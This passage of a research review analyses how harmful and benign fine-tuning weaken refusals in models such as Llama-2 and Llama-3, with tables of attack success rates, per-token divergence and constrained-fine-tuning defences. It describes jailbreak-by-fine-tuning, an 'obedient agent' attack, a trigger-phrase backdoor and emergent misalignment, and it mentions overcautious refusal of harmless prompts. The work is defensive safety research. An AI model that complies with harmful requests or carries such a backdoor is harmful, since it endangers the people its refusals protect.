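Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, made that comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with many more harmful examples. They started answers to about 300 HEx-PHI requests with a non-refusing phrase. The unmodified model then gave a harmful answer in 87% of cases, and a model fine-tuned on 4,800 harmful examples did so in 97.3%. Fine-tuning made harmful answers more common after a compliant start, but the rate was already so high that it could rise by at most about 13 percentage points.

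Starting the answer with a refusal leaves much more room. The team began every answer with "I'm sorry I cannot" and let the fine-tuned model write the rest. In another test, the original aligned model wrote the first 15 tokens, about one sentence, before the fine-tuned model took over. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) under each condition. GPT-4o judged which responses were harmful.

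| Harmful training examples | Fine-tuned model writes everything | Aligned model writes the first 15 tokens | Answer starts with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 100 | 39% | 16% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 57% | 65% |
| 4,800 | 96% | 72% | 78% |

After 100 examples, the model had stopped refusing many requests on its own, but when its response was made to start with a refusal, it still kept refusing in 94% of cases. This would be expected if fine-tuning had mostly changed the opening tokens. After 1,000 examples, the model abandoned the imposed refusal about two-thirds of the time. Fine-tuning must have changed the later tokens by then, because the imposed opening was the same for every model.

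Other models had similar results. After fine-tuning on 4,800 harmful examples, the ASR for responses that began with a refusal was 87% for Gemma-2-9B-it and 93% for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

These results fit the prediction that longer training affects tokens further into the response, but they don't show why. Kazdan and colleagues ran their main comparison for a single pass over the data, so more examples also meant more updates. The later tokens may have changed because the training lasted longer, because the examples were more varied, or both.

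One can estimate how much each part of the change contributed by treating the response as two steps, as in the earlier example. Write $R$ for a response that opens with a refusal and $H$ for one that turns out harmful. For a harmful request,

$$P(H) = P(R)\,P(H \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(H \mid \text{not } R)$$

The unmodified Llama-3 model opened with a refusal 90.67% of the time, and the model trained on 4,800 examples did so 3.7% of the time. Combining these rates with the results for imposed openings gives an estimated ASR for each mixture of old and new behaviour:

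| Openings | What follows the opening | Estimated ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Unmodified | 11% |
| Fine-tuned | Unmodified | 84% |
| Unmodified | Fine-tuned | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 97% |

The top and bottom rows are close to the measured values of 8.7% and 96%, so the imposed openings seem to be reasonable substitutes for the models' own. The middle rows show that the new openings alone would have done most of the damage, and so would the new later predictions, even if the model had kept its refusals.

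The 78% rate reflects more than a return to the base model's behaviour. In the earlier experiment on base models, at most 16.4% of responses were harmful when they began with a refusal prefix. The rate here is nearly five times as high, although the comparison is rough because the models, exact prefixes and judging differ. Heavy harmful fine-tuning appears to have overridden the base model's tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun, even though compliant answers do not normally contain refusals.

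A measurement by token position also suggests that harmful fine-tuning changes more than the opening of a response. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. At each token of the training data, they calculated how far the fine-tuned model diverged from the aligned model, then subtracted how far it diverged from a reference model they had trained only on harmful data. A higher result meant that the fine-tuned model had moved further from the aligned model towards the harmful one.

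Scores were highest at the first few tokens, but some middle and late tokens also scored high, ranging from clearly relevant words such as "crime" to words that look harmless. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the training loss improved safety compared with normal fine-tuning but worsened performance on the ordinary task.

Li and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of a change in later tokens than the imposed refusals are. The late position they highlight is token 7, just past the opening. They also measured on the training data, where two models trained on similar harmful answers may agree only because both have picked up the same style. Harmful datasets also differ in how much they raise the ASR. In the *GradShield* experiments, 100 question-and-answer pairs with directly harmful content raised it to 98%, while 100 examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data, the kind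 Li and colleagues used, raised it only to 16%.

### Harm that spreads to unrelated requests

A model fine-tuned to write insecure code or give bad medical advice may also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. No published study appears to have measured how such a model's per-token divergence varies by position in the response. The closest studies either examine individual tokens without sorting them by position or treat the response as a whole.

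The three models in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside their training subject. Training raised the probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one in nearly every test pair. Each pair has a single score for the complete answers, so the shift could have arisen at any position in the answer.

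Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, calculated how much fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad medical advice raised the log probability of each of 409,330 tokens in that advice. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. Many of these top tokens were words that made the advice sound more certain than it should, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and few were medical terms.

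They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the same advice but left the 40% of tokens with the largest increases out of the loss. This cut the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 8.6% to 0.4%, while leaving out a random 40% cut it only to 8.0%. The selected tokens tended to be the least predictable, so omitting them removed much more than 40% of the training signal.

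The concentration is in a few tokens, but these probably don't all come early, since they include words like "completely" and "perfectly", which can appear wherever an answer offers reassurance. The top 5% of tokens could in principle all lie in the first five positions, which make up 8% of the text because the answers average about 60 tokens.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, its aligned version and a version further trained on insecure code, token by token through a response. The paper plots only one example, in which the prompt asked for a wish and the answer began "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me". Giordani kept a running total of the log probabilities that each model gave to the answer's tokens. As the answer became more unethical, the aligned model's total fell further below the other two, which stayed close together.

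Giordani suggests that training on insecure code erodes alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. After the words "I wish I could", the aligned model strongly favoured continuations such as "help" and "provide", while the base model and the model trained on insecure code spread their probability more widely, over words that included "control" and "erase".

The harmful word comes at about the fifth token of this answer, so the example doesn't separate early changes from late ones. But it does show a kind of harm that doesn't involve removing a refusal, because an aligned model has no reason to refuse when asked to make a wish. All three models could start with the same four words.

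## What benign fine-tuning changes, and why

Benign fine-tuning also appears to change a model's responses to harmful requests most at the opening tokens. There is less evidence for this than for harmful fine-tuning, because few researchers have measured the change directly. The effect is also harder to explain, because the training data are unrelated to harmful requests.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. One is that the training answers lack the friendly openings the aligned model usually produces, which causes large updates that also affect its refusals. The other is that some harmless examples train the model to answer where it would have refused.

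### Ten updates on summaries and database queries

Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless datasets. SAMSum pairs chats with short summaries, and SQL Create Context pairs questions about a database with the queries that answer them. At the start of training, the gradient norm was much larger at the first few tokens of the training answers than at later ones, as it was for harmful data. The attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI also rose early:

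| Weight updates | SQL Create Context | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| More than 600 | 14.9% | 25.5% |

Ten updates cover at most 640 examples, yet they account for 90% of the total rise on the SQL data and 86% on SAMSum.

The last row may contain a copying error. Its figures, 14.9% and 25.5%, also appear in the paper's main results as the aligned model's starting scores on the two tasks, where the final ASRs are 15.4% and 23.4%. The conclusion is the same with either pair, since most of the loss comes in the first ten updates.

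The argument is incomplete because the gradient profile doesn't show which predictions change when the model receives a harmful request. The team also plotted per-token divergence on HEx-PHI for harmful fine-tuning, but neither the 2024 preprint nor the version published in 2025 has such a plot for benign data. The token-level analysis by Li and colleagues can't provide this evidence either, because about a fifth of their training examples were harmful.

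### Divergence on harmful requests

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its filter estimates how far each benign example will push a model towards compliance. It does this by measuring how the model's activations differ between the training answer and the end of the prompt, along a direction that separates harmful answers from refusals.

To test the filter, they ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly and fine-tuned three models on either the 1,000 highest-risk or 1,000 lowest-risk examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned on 10,000 random examples. The table gives the share of responses to HEx-PHI that a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled harmful.

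| Model and data source | Aligned model | 1,000 low-risk | 1,000 high-risk | 10,000 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 5.9% | 0.3% | 39.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 5.9% | 1.4% | 91.0% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 7.9% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 7.9% | 1.4% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 10.7% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 10.7% | 8.3% | 83.0% | 76.2% |

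The low-risk examples made every model slightly safer than before fine-tuning, while the high-risk examples made every model less safe. The paper also gives results for 1,000 random examples, but on HEx-PHI these are identical for Alpaca and Dolly in all three models, which looks like a copying error.

Zhang and colleagues then measured the per-token divergence from the aligned model on HEx-PHI. The divergence stayed very small after training on low-risk examples but was much larger after training on high-risk examples, especially at the opening tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues found the same general pattern for harmful fine-tuning.

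The paper doesn't state the direction of the KL divergence or which text the models were conditioned on. HEx-PHI contains requests but no answers, so some model must have written the responses. If each fine-tuned model wrote its own, part of the gap between the two curves would arise because the models refused at different rates.

This problem does not arise at the first token. Only the prompt comes before it, so any gap there must come from the models. Divergence at later tokens is harder to interpret, and a low value could again mean that the aligned model had little resistance there to begin with.

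Some of the high-risk examples are also mildly improper. One that Zhang and colleagues print explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school. But such content can't account for the whole effect. The team also ranked the Dolly examples with Llama-Guard-3-8B, and fine-tuning on the 1,000 scored least likely to be unsafe still raised the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B from 5.9% to 44.5%.

In Dolly, the high-risk examples had longer answers and were more often brainstorming tasks or open-ended questions. The low-risk examples were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage.

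The training tokens that cause the damage can be at different positions from the predictions that change. An earlier method, Bi-Anchoring, ranks examples using gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer. The 1,000 Alpaca examples it ranked highest raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B to 11.4%, compared with 22.4% for the examples that DataShield ranked highest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the damaging signal often lies later in the answer.

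If so, later tokens in the training data could help change how a model opens its responses. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because Bi-Anchoring uses gradients and DataShield uses activations, so they differ in more than the number of tokens they consider. The gap was also proportionally much smaller on Dolly with Llama-3-8B, at 79.3% against 91.0%.

### Distance from the base model

Djuhera and colleagues also plotted per-token divergence after benign fine-tuning, but they compared the fine-tuned models with the base model instead of the aligned one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three telecommunications datasets and tested it on HEx-PHI and on TeleHarm, their own set of 125 harmful requests about communication networks. The table gives the share of responses that Llama-Guard-3-8B classified as harmful. The update counts follow from the reported dataset sizes, batch size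 and number of passes.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Approximate updates | TeleHarm | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| TSpecLLM | 80 | 10 | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| TeleQnA | 8,000 | 1,000 | 16.0% | 11.8% |
| TeleData | 600,000 | 30,000 | 22.0% | 14.1% |

Roughly ten updates on TeleHarm did as much damage as about 1,000 on a different dataset. This fits the early loss that Qi, Panda and colleagues saw in Llama-2, although the runs and data were different.

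All three fine-tuned models diverged strongly from the base model at the first few tokens and much less later. This early divergence means that some of the aligned model's behaviour survived fine-tuning, since a full return to the base model's behaviour would reduce the divergence to zero.

The order of the curves fits this reading. The model trained on TSpecLLM stayed furthest from the base model and was the least harmful on HEx-PHI, while the one trained on TeleData came closest to the base model and was the most harmful.

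Djuhera and colleagues' harmfulness scores show that fine-tuning on telecommunications data reduced safety, but their token-level plot, which they describe as proof of this, does not show it on its own. The comparison they describe leaves out the unmodified aligned model, so we can't tell how much of the opening peak fine-tuning removed. The low values at later tokens also don't show that fine-tuning moved the model towards its base model there, because the aligned model was already fairly close to the base model at those tokens.

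The same study found much higher rates, 73.0% and 88.5% on HEx-PHI, for two publicly available telecommunications models. Their developers had continued pre-training on telecommunications text and then trained the models to follow instructions, using no safety examples. These rates mostly reflect a lack of safety training, so they aren't evidence of how much safety benign fine-tuning removes.

### The missing greeting

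Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that the damage begins because the fine-tuning answers open differently from a chat model's usual answers. Instruction training makes an aligned model assign very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when it answers a normal request. The answers in SAMSum and SQL Create Context start directly with the summary or the query. The model assigns low probability to these first tokens, so they produce large gradients, as explained earlier for harmful data.

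The team hypothesizes that these large updates also disrupt how the model begins its refusals. This could happen because the same weights produce the first token of every response.

A simple calculation shows how much a partial spillover could matter. Measure each probability $p$ by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the aligned model starts directly with the answer 1% of the time, both for summaries and for harmful requests, and that fine-tuning raises this to 99% for summaries. The log-odds for summaries rise from about −4.6 to 4.6, a shift of 9.2. The probability of a direct answer to a harmful request then depends on how much of that shift carries over:

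| Share of the shift that carries over | Probability of a direct answer to a harmful request |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One tenth | 2.5% |
| One quarter | 9% |
| One half | 50% |

Small differences in spillover could therefore produce very different attack success rates. The calculation doesn't explain why any of the shift should carry over, and that part of the hypothesis still needs evidence.

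Safety falls during the early updates, when the gradients at the start of the response are largest, which supports the hypothesis. Raising the learning rate gradually over those updates also prevents most of the decline in safety, as described in the next section.

The results for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT offer some further support. The score on the SQL data measures an answer's word overlap with the reference query, so adding a greeting or an explanation lowers it. Before fine-tuning, Gemma scored 88.0% and Llama-2 scored 14.9%, so Gemma's answers already looked much more like the training data. Fine-tuning then raised Gemma's ASR from 1.8% to 2.8% and Llama-2's from 1.5% to 15.4%.

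On SAMSum, the two models' starting scores were much closer (36.0% for Gemma and 25.5% for Llama-2). Yet Gemma's ASR rose only to 2.0%, compared with 23.4% for Llama-2, so similarity to the training answers can't be the whole explanation. Gemma's learning rate was also a quarter of Llama-2's. That rate was high enough for harmful examples to raise Gemma's ASR to 81.6%, but it may have limited the damage from benign data.

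One result is harder to fit with this explanation. Solutions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also start straight away with the working, yet training on them raised Llama-2's ASR only to 3.3%. Llama-2 may already have been likely to open mathematics answers this way, but the team doesn't plot the GSM8K gradients that could help test this.

Many of the low-risk examples in DataShield are equally direct. One answers a true-or-false question with "It is false." Training on 1,000 examples of this kind made the models safer, so a direct start is not enough to weaken refusals. It might still weaken them when the model was very likely to open with a greeting before fine-tuning, as Llama-2 apparently was. Researchers could test this more directly by adding the usual greeting back to the training answers and checking whether safety still falls.

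### Learning to answer instead of refusing

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that benign and harmful data can both teach a model to answer requests it would have refused. A harmful example does this directly, because the aligned model would refuse the request and the training answer complies. A harmless example can do the same if the request merely sounds dangerous. An overcautious model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, and training on a helpful answer would make that refusal less likely. This change may carry over to requests that really are harmful.

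To test this, the team fine-tuned three models on 1,000 harmless prompts that the aligned model was inclined to refuse, paired with harmless answers. The Llama Guard classifier flagged none of these examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 34.2% of the prompts before training and 1.9% afterwards.

They compared this with training on ordinary Alpaca data and on openly harmful data. Another model scored each response to a harmful request on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table gives the average scores on AdvBench.

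| Model | Ordinary Alpaca | Harmless prompts the model tends to refuse | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The order was the same on two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models fine-tuned on harmless prompts they had tended to refuse scored 1.92 to 2.78, compared with 1.08 to 1.69 for models fine-tuned on ordinary Alpaca data and 3.24 to 3.97 for models fine-tuned on harmful data.

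These averages are more informative here than the team's ASR, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. After training on the harmless prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR on AdvBench reached 94%, but its average harm score was 2.82, so many of those responses can't have been very harmful.

### Same answers, different expectations

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the prompts from that of the answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues made four versions of a dataset, each with the same 100 harmless answers but with prompts that differed in how likely they were to trigger a refusal. They measured this by computing the aligned model's average loss per token on a fixed refusal sentence. A lower loss means that the model assigns the refusal a higher probability. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version for 250 updates.

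| Refusal loss before training | Prompts refused before training | Harm score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

A loss of 1.19 means that each token of the refusal typically has a probability of about 30%, and a loss of 0.26 means about 77%. As the refusals became more likely, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. Training on the original prompts with the same answers gave a score of 1.00, close to the untrained model's 1.01.

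The answers were identical, so a missing greeting in the training data can't explain the rise. The conditions differed in how the model was likely to respond. When it was likely to refuse, the first token of a helpful answer was presumably less probable and produced a larger gradient. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the harm came from training against refusals in particular or from larger updates at the opening in general. It also used only one random seed.

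Wang, Hu and colleagues tried to isolate the direction of the change by pairing the 1,000 prompts with refusals instead of answers. The resulting models gave no harmful responses to AdvBench. But in a separate test of ordinary requests, the model trained on a single refusal sentence refused all of them, and the one trained on more varied refusals refused 66.5%. A model that refuses almost everything will pass a safety test whatever the explanation, and they describe this control as unresolved.

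Training a model to answer harmless prompts it had refused didn't always weaken its safety either. In two other datasets, the aligned model initially refused 91% and 94% of the harmless prompts. After training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 69% for the first dataset but only 5% for the second. The team attributes the difference to a superficial pattern in the second dataset, which let the model learn a narrow exception instead of becoming more compliant generally.

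A dataset can also make a model somewhat less safe even if the model would have refused few of its prompts. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their resemblance to harmful data. The model initially refused only 2% of these prompts, but its AdvBench score rose to 1.59, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca. It must have learned to comply with harmful requests partly from examples it was already willing to answer.

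The activation measurements in DataShield fit this broader version of the idea. After benign fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's internal states still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but on harmful prompts, its activations at the last prompt token had moved considerably in the direction associated with compliance. This shift was present before the model wrote anything, so it could affect the first token of the response.

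### How similar are the weight changes?

If harmless and harmful data train a model to do the same thing, they might also change its weights in similar ways. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B after 25 updates, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

One harmless dataset contained prompts that the model tended to refuse, and the other contained the original versions of those prompts with the same answers. The table shows how closely the weight update from fine-tuning on each dataset matched the updates from two harmful datasets, LLM-LAT and Shadow Alignment. The comparison first covers one complete set of weight matrices, then only the 5% of weights where the two harmless updates differed most.

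| Weights compared | Harmful dataset | Prompts the model tends to refuse | Original prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | LLM-LAT | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| All | Shadow Alignment | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Selected 5% | LLM-LAT | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Selected 5% | Shadow Alignment | 0.23 | 0.20 |

On the selected weights, prompts that the model tended to refuse produced updates somewhat closer to those from harmful data. The differences are small, especially for Shadow Alignment. At a cosine of 0.13, the shared direction accounts for under 2% of the update's squared length.

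However, low similarity isn't strong evidence against the hypothesis. The two harmful datasets had a similarity of only 0.28 to each other on the same weights, even though both teach harmful compliance. The comparison adds little to the evidence from the models' behaviour.

### When safe-looking updates change direction

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a more mathematical explanation: benign training can start in a direction that has no effect on safety and then curve into one that does.

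Write $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ for the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If training follows the gradient in very small steps for a short time $\tau$, the weights change by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\tau g + \frac{\tau^2}{2} H g$$

Suppose moving the weights along a direction $u$ affects safety. If $g$ is perpendicular to $u$, the first term doesn't move the weights along $u$, but the second does unless $Hg$ is also perpendicular to $u$. Checking only the first gradients could therefore miss the risk to safety.

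This could explain how unrelated data affect refusals, but it doesn't predict which tokens will change. The movement along $u$ also starts slowly, because it grows with the square of $\tau$. This slow start doesn't obviously fit Llama-2, which lost most of its safety in ten updates, though the gradients at the opening tokens might be large enough for the second term to matter even in that time.

### Why Alpaca did so little damage in one study

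Ordinary Alpaca data barely affected the models in *Safety Offset Learning*, yet 10,000 Alpaca examples raised the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 7.9% to 34.5% in DataShield. Both teams used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LoRA and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but other settings differed:

| Setting | Wang, Hu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca examples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Examples processed, counting repeats | 1,200 | 30,000 |
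| Approximate updates | 300 | 1,900 |
| Weight matrices adapted per layer | 2 | 7 |
| Harmful requests | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
| Result | Harm score of 1.13 out of 5 | ASR of 34.5% |

Zhang and colleagues processed 25 times as many examples and adapted more of the model, so the greater damage they found is not surprising. Wang, Hu and colleagues also used a cleaned version of Alpaca. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most.

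The results for SAMSum differ in the same way. In *Safety Offset Learning*, training on 1,000 SAMSum examples alone left the ASR on AdvBench at 2%. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 on at most 640 examples, and its ASR on HEx-PHI rose to 22.1%. Their model was older, and they apparently trained all its weights instead of using LoRA.

Training all of a model's weights on even a very small benign dataset can severely damage its safety behaviour. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that attack success rates on HEx-PHI reached up to 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 benign examples. LoRA reduced this early loss of safety, but its protection weakened with more data. The team had safety-trained at least some of the models itself, and these may lose their safety behaviour more easily than models released by large companies.

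Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did comparable damage whether the examples were random, had the gradients that conflicted most with safety, or had those that conflicted least. In DataShield, however, Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of examples could determine whether a model became safer or much less safe. They selected examples by their effect on activations, used ten times as many as Guo and colleagues, and trained with LoRA. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

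## Protecting the opening tokens: do both kinds of training respond alike?

Divergence profiles show where fine-tuning changed a model, but not whether those changes made it less safe. One way to test this is to fine-tune on the same data while keeping the model's predictions for the opening tokens close to the aligned model's. If the model then stays safe, the changes at those positions contributed to the loss of safety in ordinary fine-tuning.

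Qi, Panda and colleagues protected the opening tokens while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat and prevented most of the loss of safety from both harmful and benign data. Their control runs showed that protecting these tokens helped against harmful examples, but that nearly all of the benefit on benign chat summaries came from starting the training more gently.

### How constrained fine-tuning works

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing up the probability of each target token in the training data. Constrained fine-tuning weakens that push as the token becomes more probable than it was in the aligned model. Its loss is

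$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. To see what this does, write

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

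This difference is zero when training starts and becomes negative as the target token gains probability. Each token contributes $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log(1+e^{\beta_t \Delta_t})$ to the loss.

When $\beta_t$ is close to zero, this is approximately

$$\frac{2\log 2}{\beta_t} + \Delta_t$$

The first term is a constant, and $\Delta_t$ differs from the ordinary loss only by the aligned model's log probability, which doesn't change during training. A very small $\beta_t$ therefore gives ordinary fine-tuning.

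When $\beta_t$ is very large, a token's contribution to the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$. This is zero whenever the target token is at least as probable as it was in the aligned model, so raising its probability further doesn't reduce the loss. Qi, Panda and colleagues prove that this limiting loss reaches zero only if the two models' predictions match exactly. But the proof assumes that, for any given preceding text, every token in the vocabulary sometimes comes next in the data. If every answer in a dataset starts with "SELECT", a model that always starts with "SELECT" also has zero loss at that position. On real data, a strong constraint mostly removes the training pressure to change the model's predictions.

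The gradient shows the same thing more directly. For one token, it is

$$-w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)$$

which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight $w_t$. If the target token has become $k$ times as probable as in the aligned model, this weight equals $2/(1+k^{\beta_t})$:

| Rise in the target's probability | $\beta_t = 0.1$ | $\beta_t = 0.5$ | $\beta_t = 2$ |
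|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-fold | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10-fold | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100-fold | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

Qi, Panda and colleagues set $\beta_t$, which controls how strongly fine-tuning is constrained at each token position, to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 for every later token. Once a target token becomes ten times as likely as it was under the original model, its gradient is scaled to 2% of its normal size at token 3 and 89% at token 30.

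The weight never reaches zero, so the constraint only slows a change, and long enough training could still overcome it. The weight also never becomes negative, so the constraint can't reverse an early update that goes too far, except indirectly when other training examples raise competing tokens.

The constraint acts on the answers in the training data, so it protects different predictions in the two kinds of training. In harmful data, the answers open by complying with harmful requests, and the constraint directly limits how much the model learns to predict those openings. In a dataset of summaries, it limits how much the openings of summaries change, so it can help preserve refusals only through the weights that summarizing and refusing share.

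Qi, Panda and colleagues also derive the loss from reinforcement learning. They start with an objective that rewards good answers and subtracts $\beta_t$ times the per-token divergence from the aligned model. The best model for this objective multiplies each of the aligned model's token probabilities by a factor that grows with the token's value, and a larger $\beta_t$ keeps this factor closer to 1. To get the final loss, they assume that each training token is probably better than the aligned model's average choice, and drop a term that cannot be negative. So $\beta_t$ is roughly the penalty for each nat of divergence at that position, although the final loss is only a bound on the original objective and doesn't enforce that penalty exactly.

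### Results on Llama-2

The harmful run made 25 passes over the 100 harmful examples, or about 50 updates, while the benign runs made three passes over their data. The team also tested two other attacks. One used 100 "Absolutely Obedient Agent" conversations. The other planted a backdoor by training the model to answer harmful requests that contained a three-word trigger and refuse those that didn't.

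The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI and, for benign data, the score on the task itself. The backdoor figures are for requests that contain the trigger.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR before | ASR, ordinary | ASR, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Obedient agent | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
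| Backdoor | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| SAMSum | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| GSM8K | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7% | 37.4% |

The constraint reduced performance only slightly on SAMSum and SQL Create Context. On GSM8K, it removed about a quarter of the improvement over the 25.5% that Llama-2 had scored before training. The constraint also protected Gemma-1.1-7B-IT well from harmful examples, with an ASR of 1.9% instead of 81.6%, but benign data had barely harmed that model even without the constraint.

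To check that the opening tokens were responsible, the team repeated the runs with the same $\beta$ at every position:

| Measure | 0.1 everywhere | Strong at tokens 1–5 only | 0.5 everywhere | 2 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, harmful examples | 86.2% | 4.6% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
| ASR, SAMSum | 3.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Task score, SAMSum | 51.7% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 42.5% |
| Task score, GSM8K | 39.4% | 37.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% |

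The settings in the first two columns differ only at the first five tokens. On harmful examples, strengthening the constraint at those five positions lowered the ASR from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is good evidence that changes at the opening tokens cause most of the loss of safety in this run. The evidence would be stronger with a control that strongly constrains only later tokens, to show that the position matters and not just the added constraint.

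Applying the strong setting everywhere kept the model safe but left it with a score of 2.1% on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, compared with 25.5% before any fine-tuning.

On SAMSum, the first two columns differ by only 0.7 percentage points. Because the constraint wasn't the only thing that had changed, this small difference doesn't by itself show that benign data need only a weak constraint, with no special protection for the opening tokens.

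### Warm-up explains most of the benefit on SAMSum

The constrained runs in the main comparison also used warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 10 updates, but the ordinary runs did not. Qi, Panda and colleagues added warm-up because the weight $w_t$ starts at 1 at every position, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Without warm-up, a few updates at the full learning rate could stop the model from refusing before the constraint takes effect.

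They also ran every combination of the two techniques. The table gives the ASR for each.

| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warm-up only | Constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient agent | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
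| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On SAMSum, warm-up alone lowered the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone had almost no effect. On harmful examples, warm-up alone had no effect, the constraint alone removed about two thirds of the damage, and the two together removed nearly all of it.

These results also suggest that the apparent success of a weak constraint everywhere on benign data came from warm-up. Those runs almost certainly included warm-up, because the standard-constraint figures reported beside them are the ones obtained with it. On SAMSum, the ASR was 3.8% with warm-up alone and 3.9% with warm-up and the weak constraint, so the constraint contributed nothing there. Across all six datasets, adding the weak constraint to warm-up lowered the ASR by at most about six points.

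An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, repeated part of this experiment on Llama-2 with the same constraint settings. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the ASR was 87.8% with neither technique, 87.3% with warm-up only, 25.2% with the constraint only and 6.1% with both. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the constraint without warm-up lowered the ASR only from 22.1% to 20.0%. In their measurements, warm-up made the constraint more effective, although their discussion describes it as making the constraint less effective.

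### Different mechanisms or different strengths?

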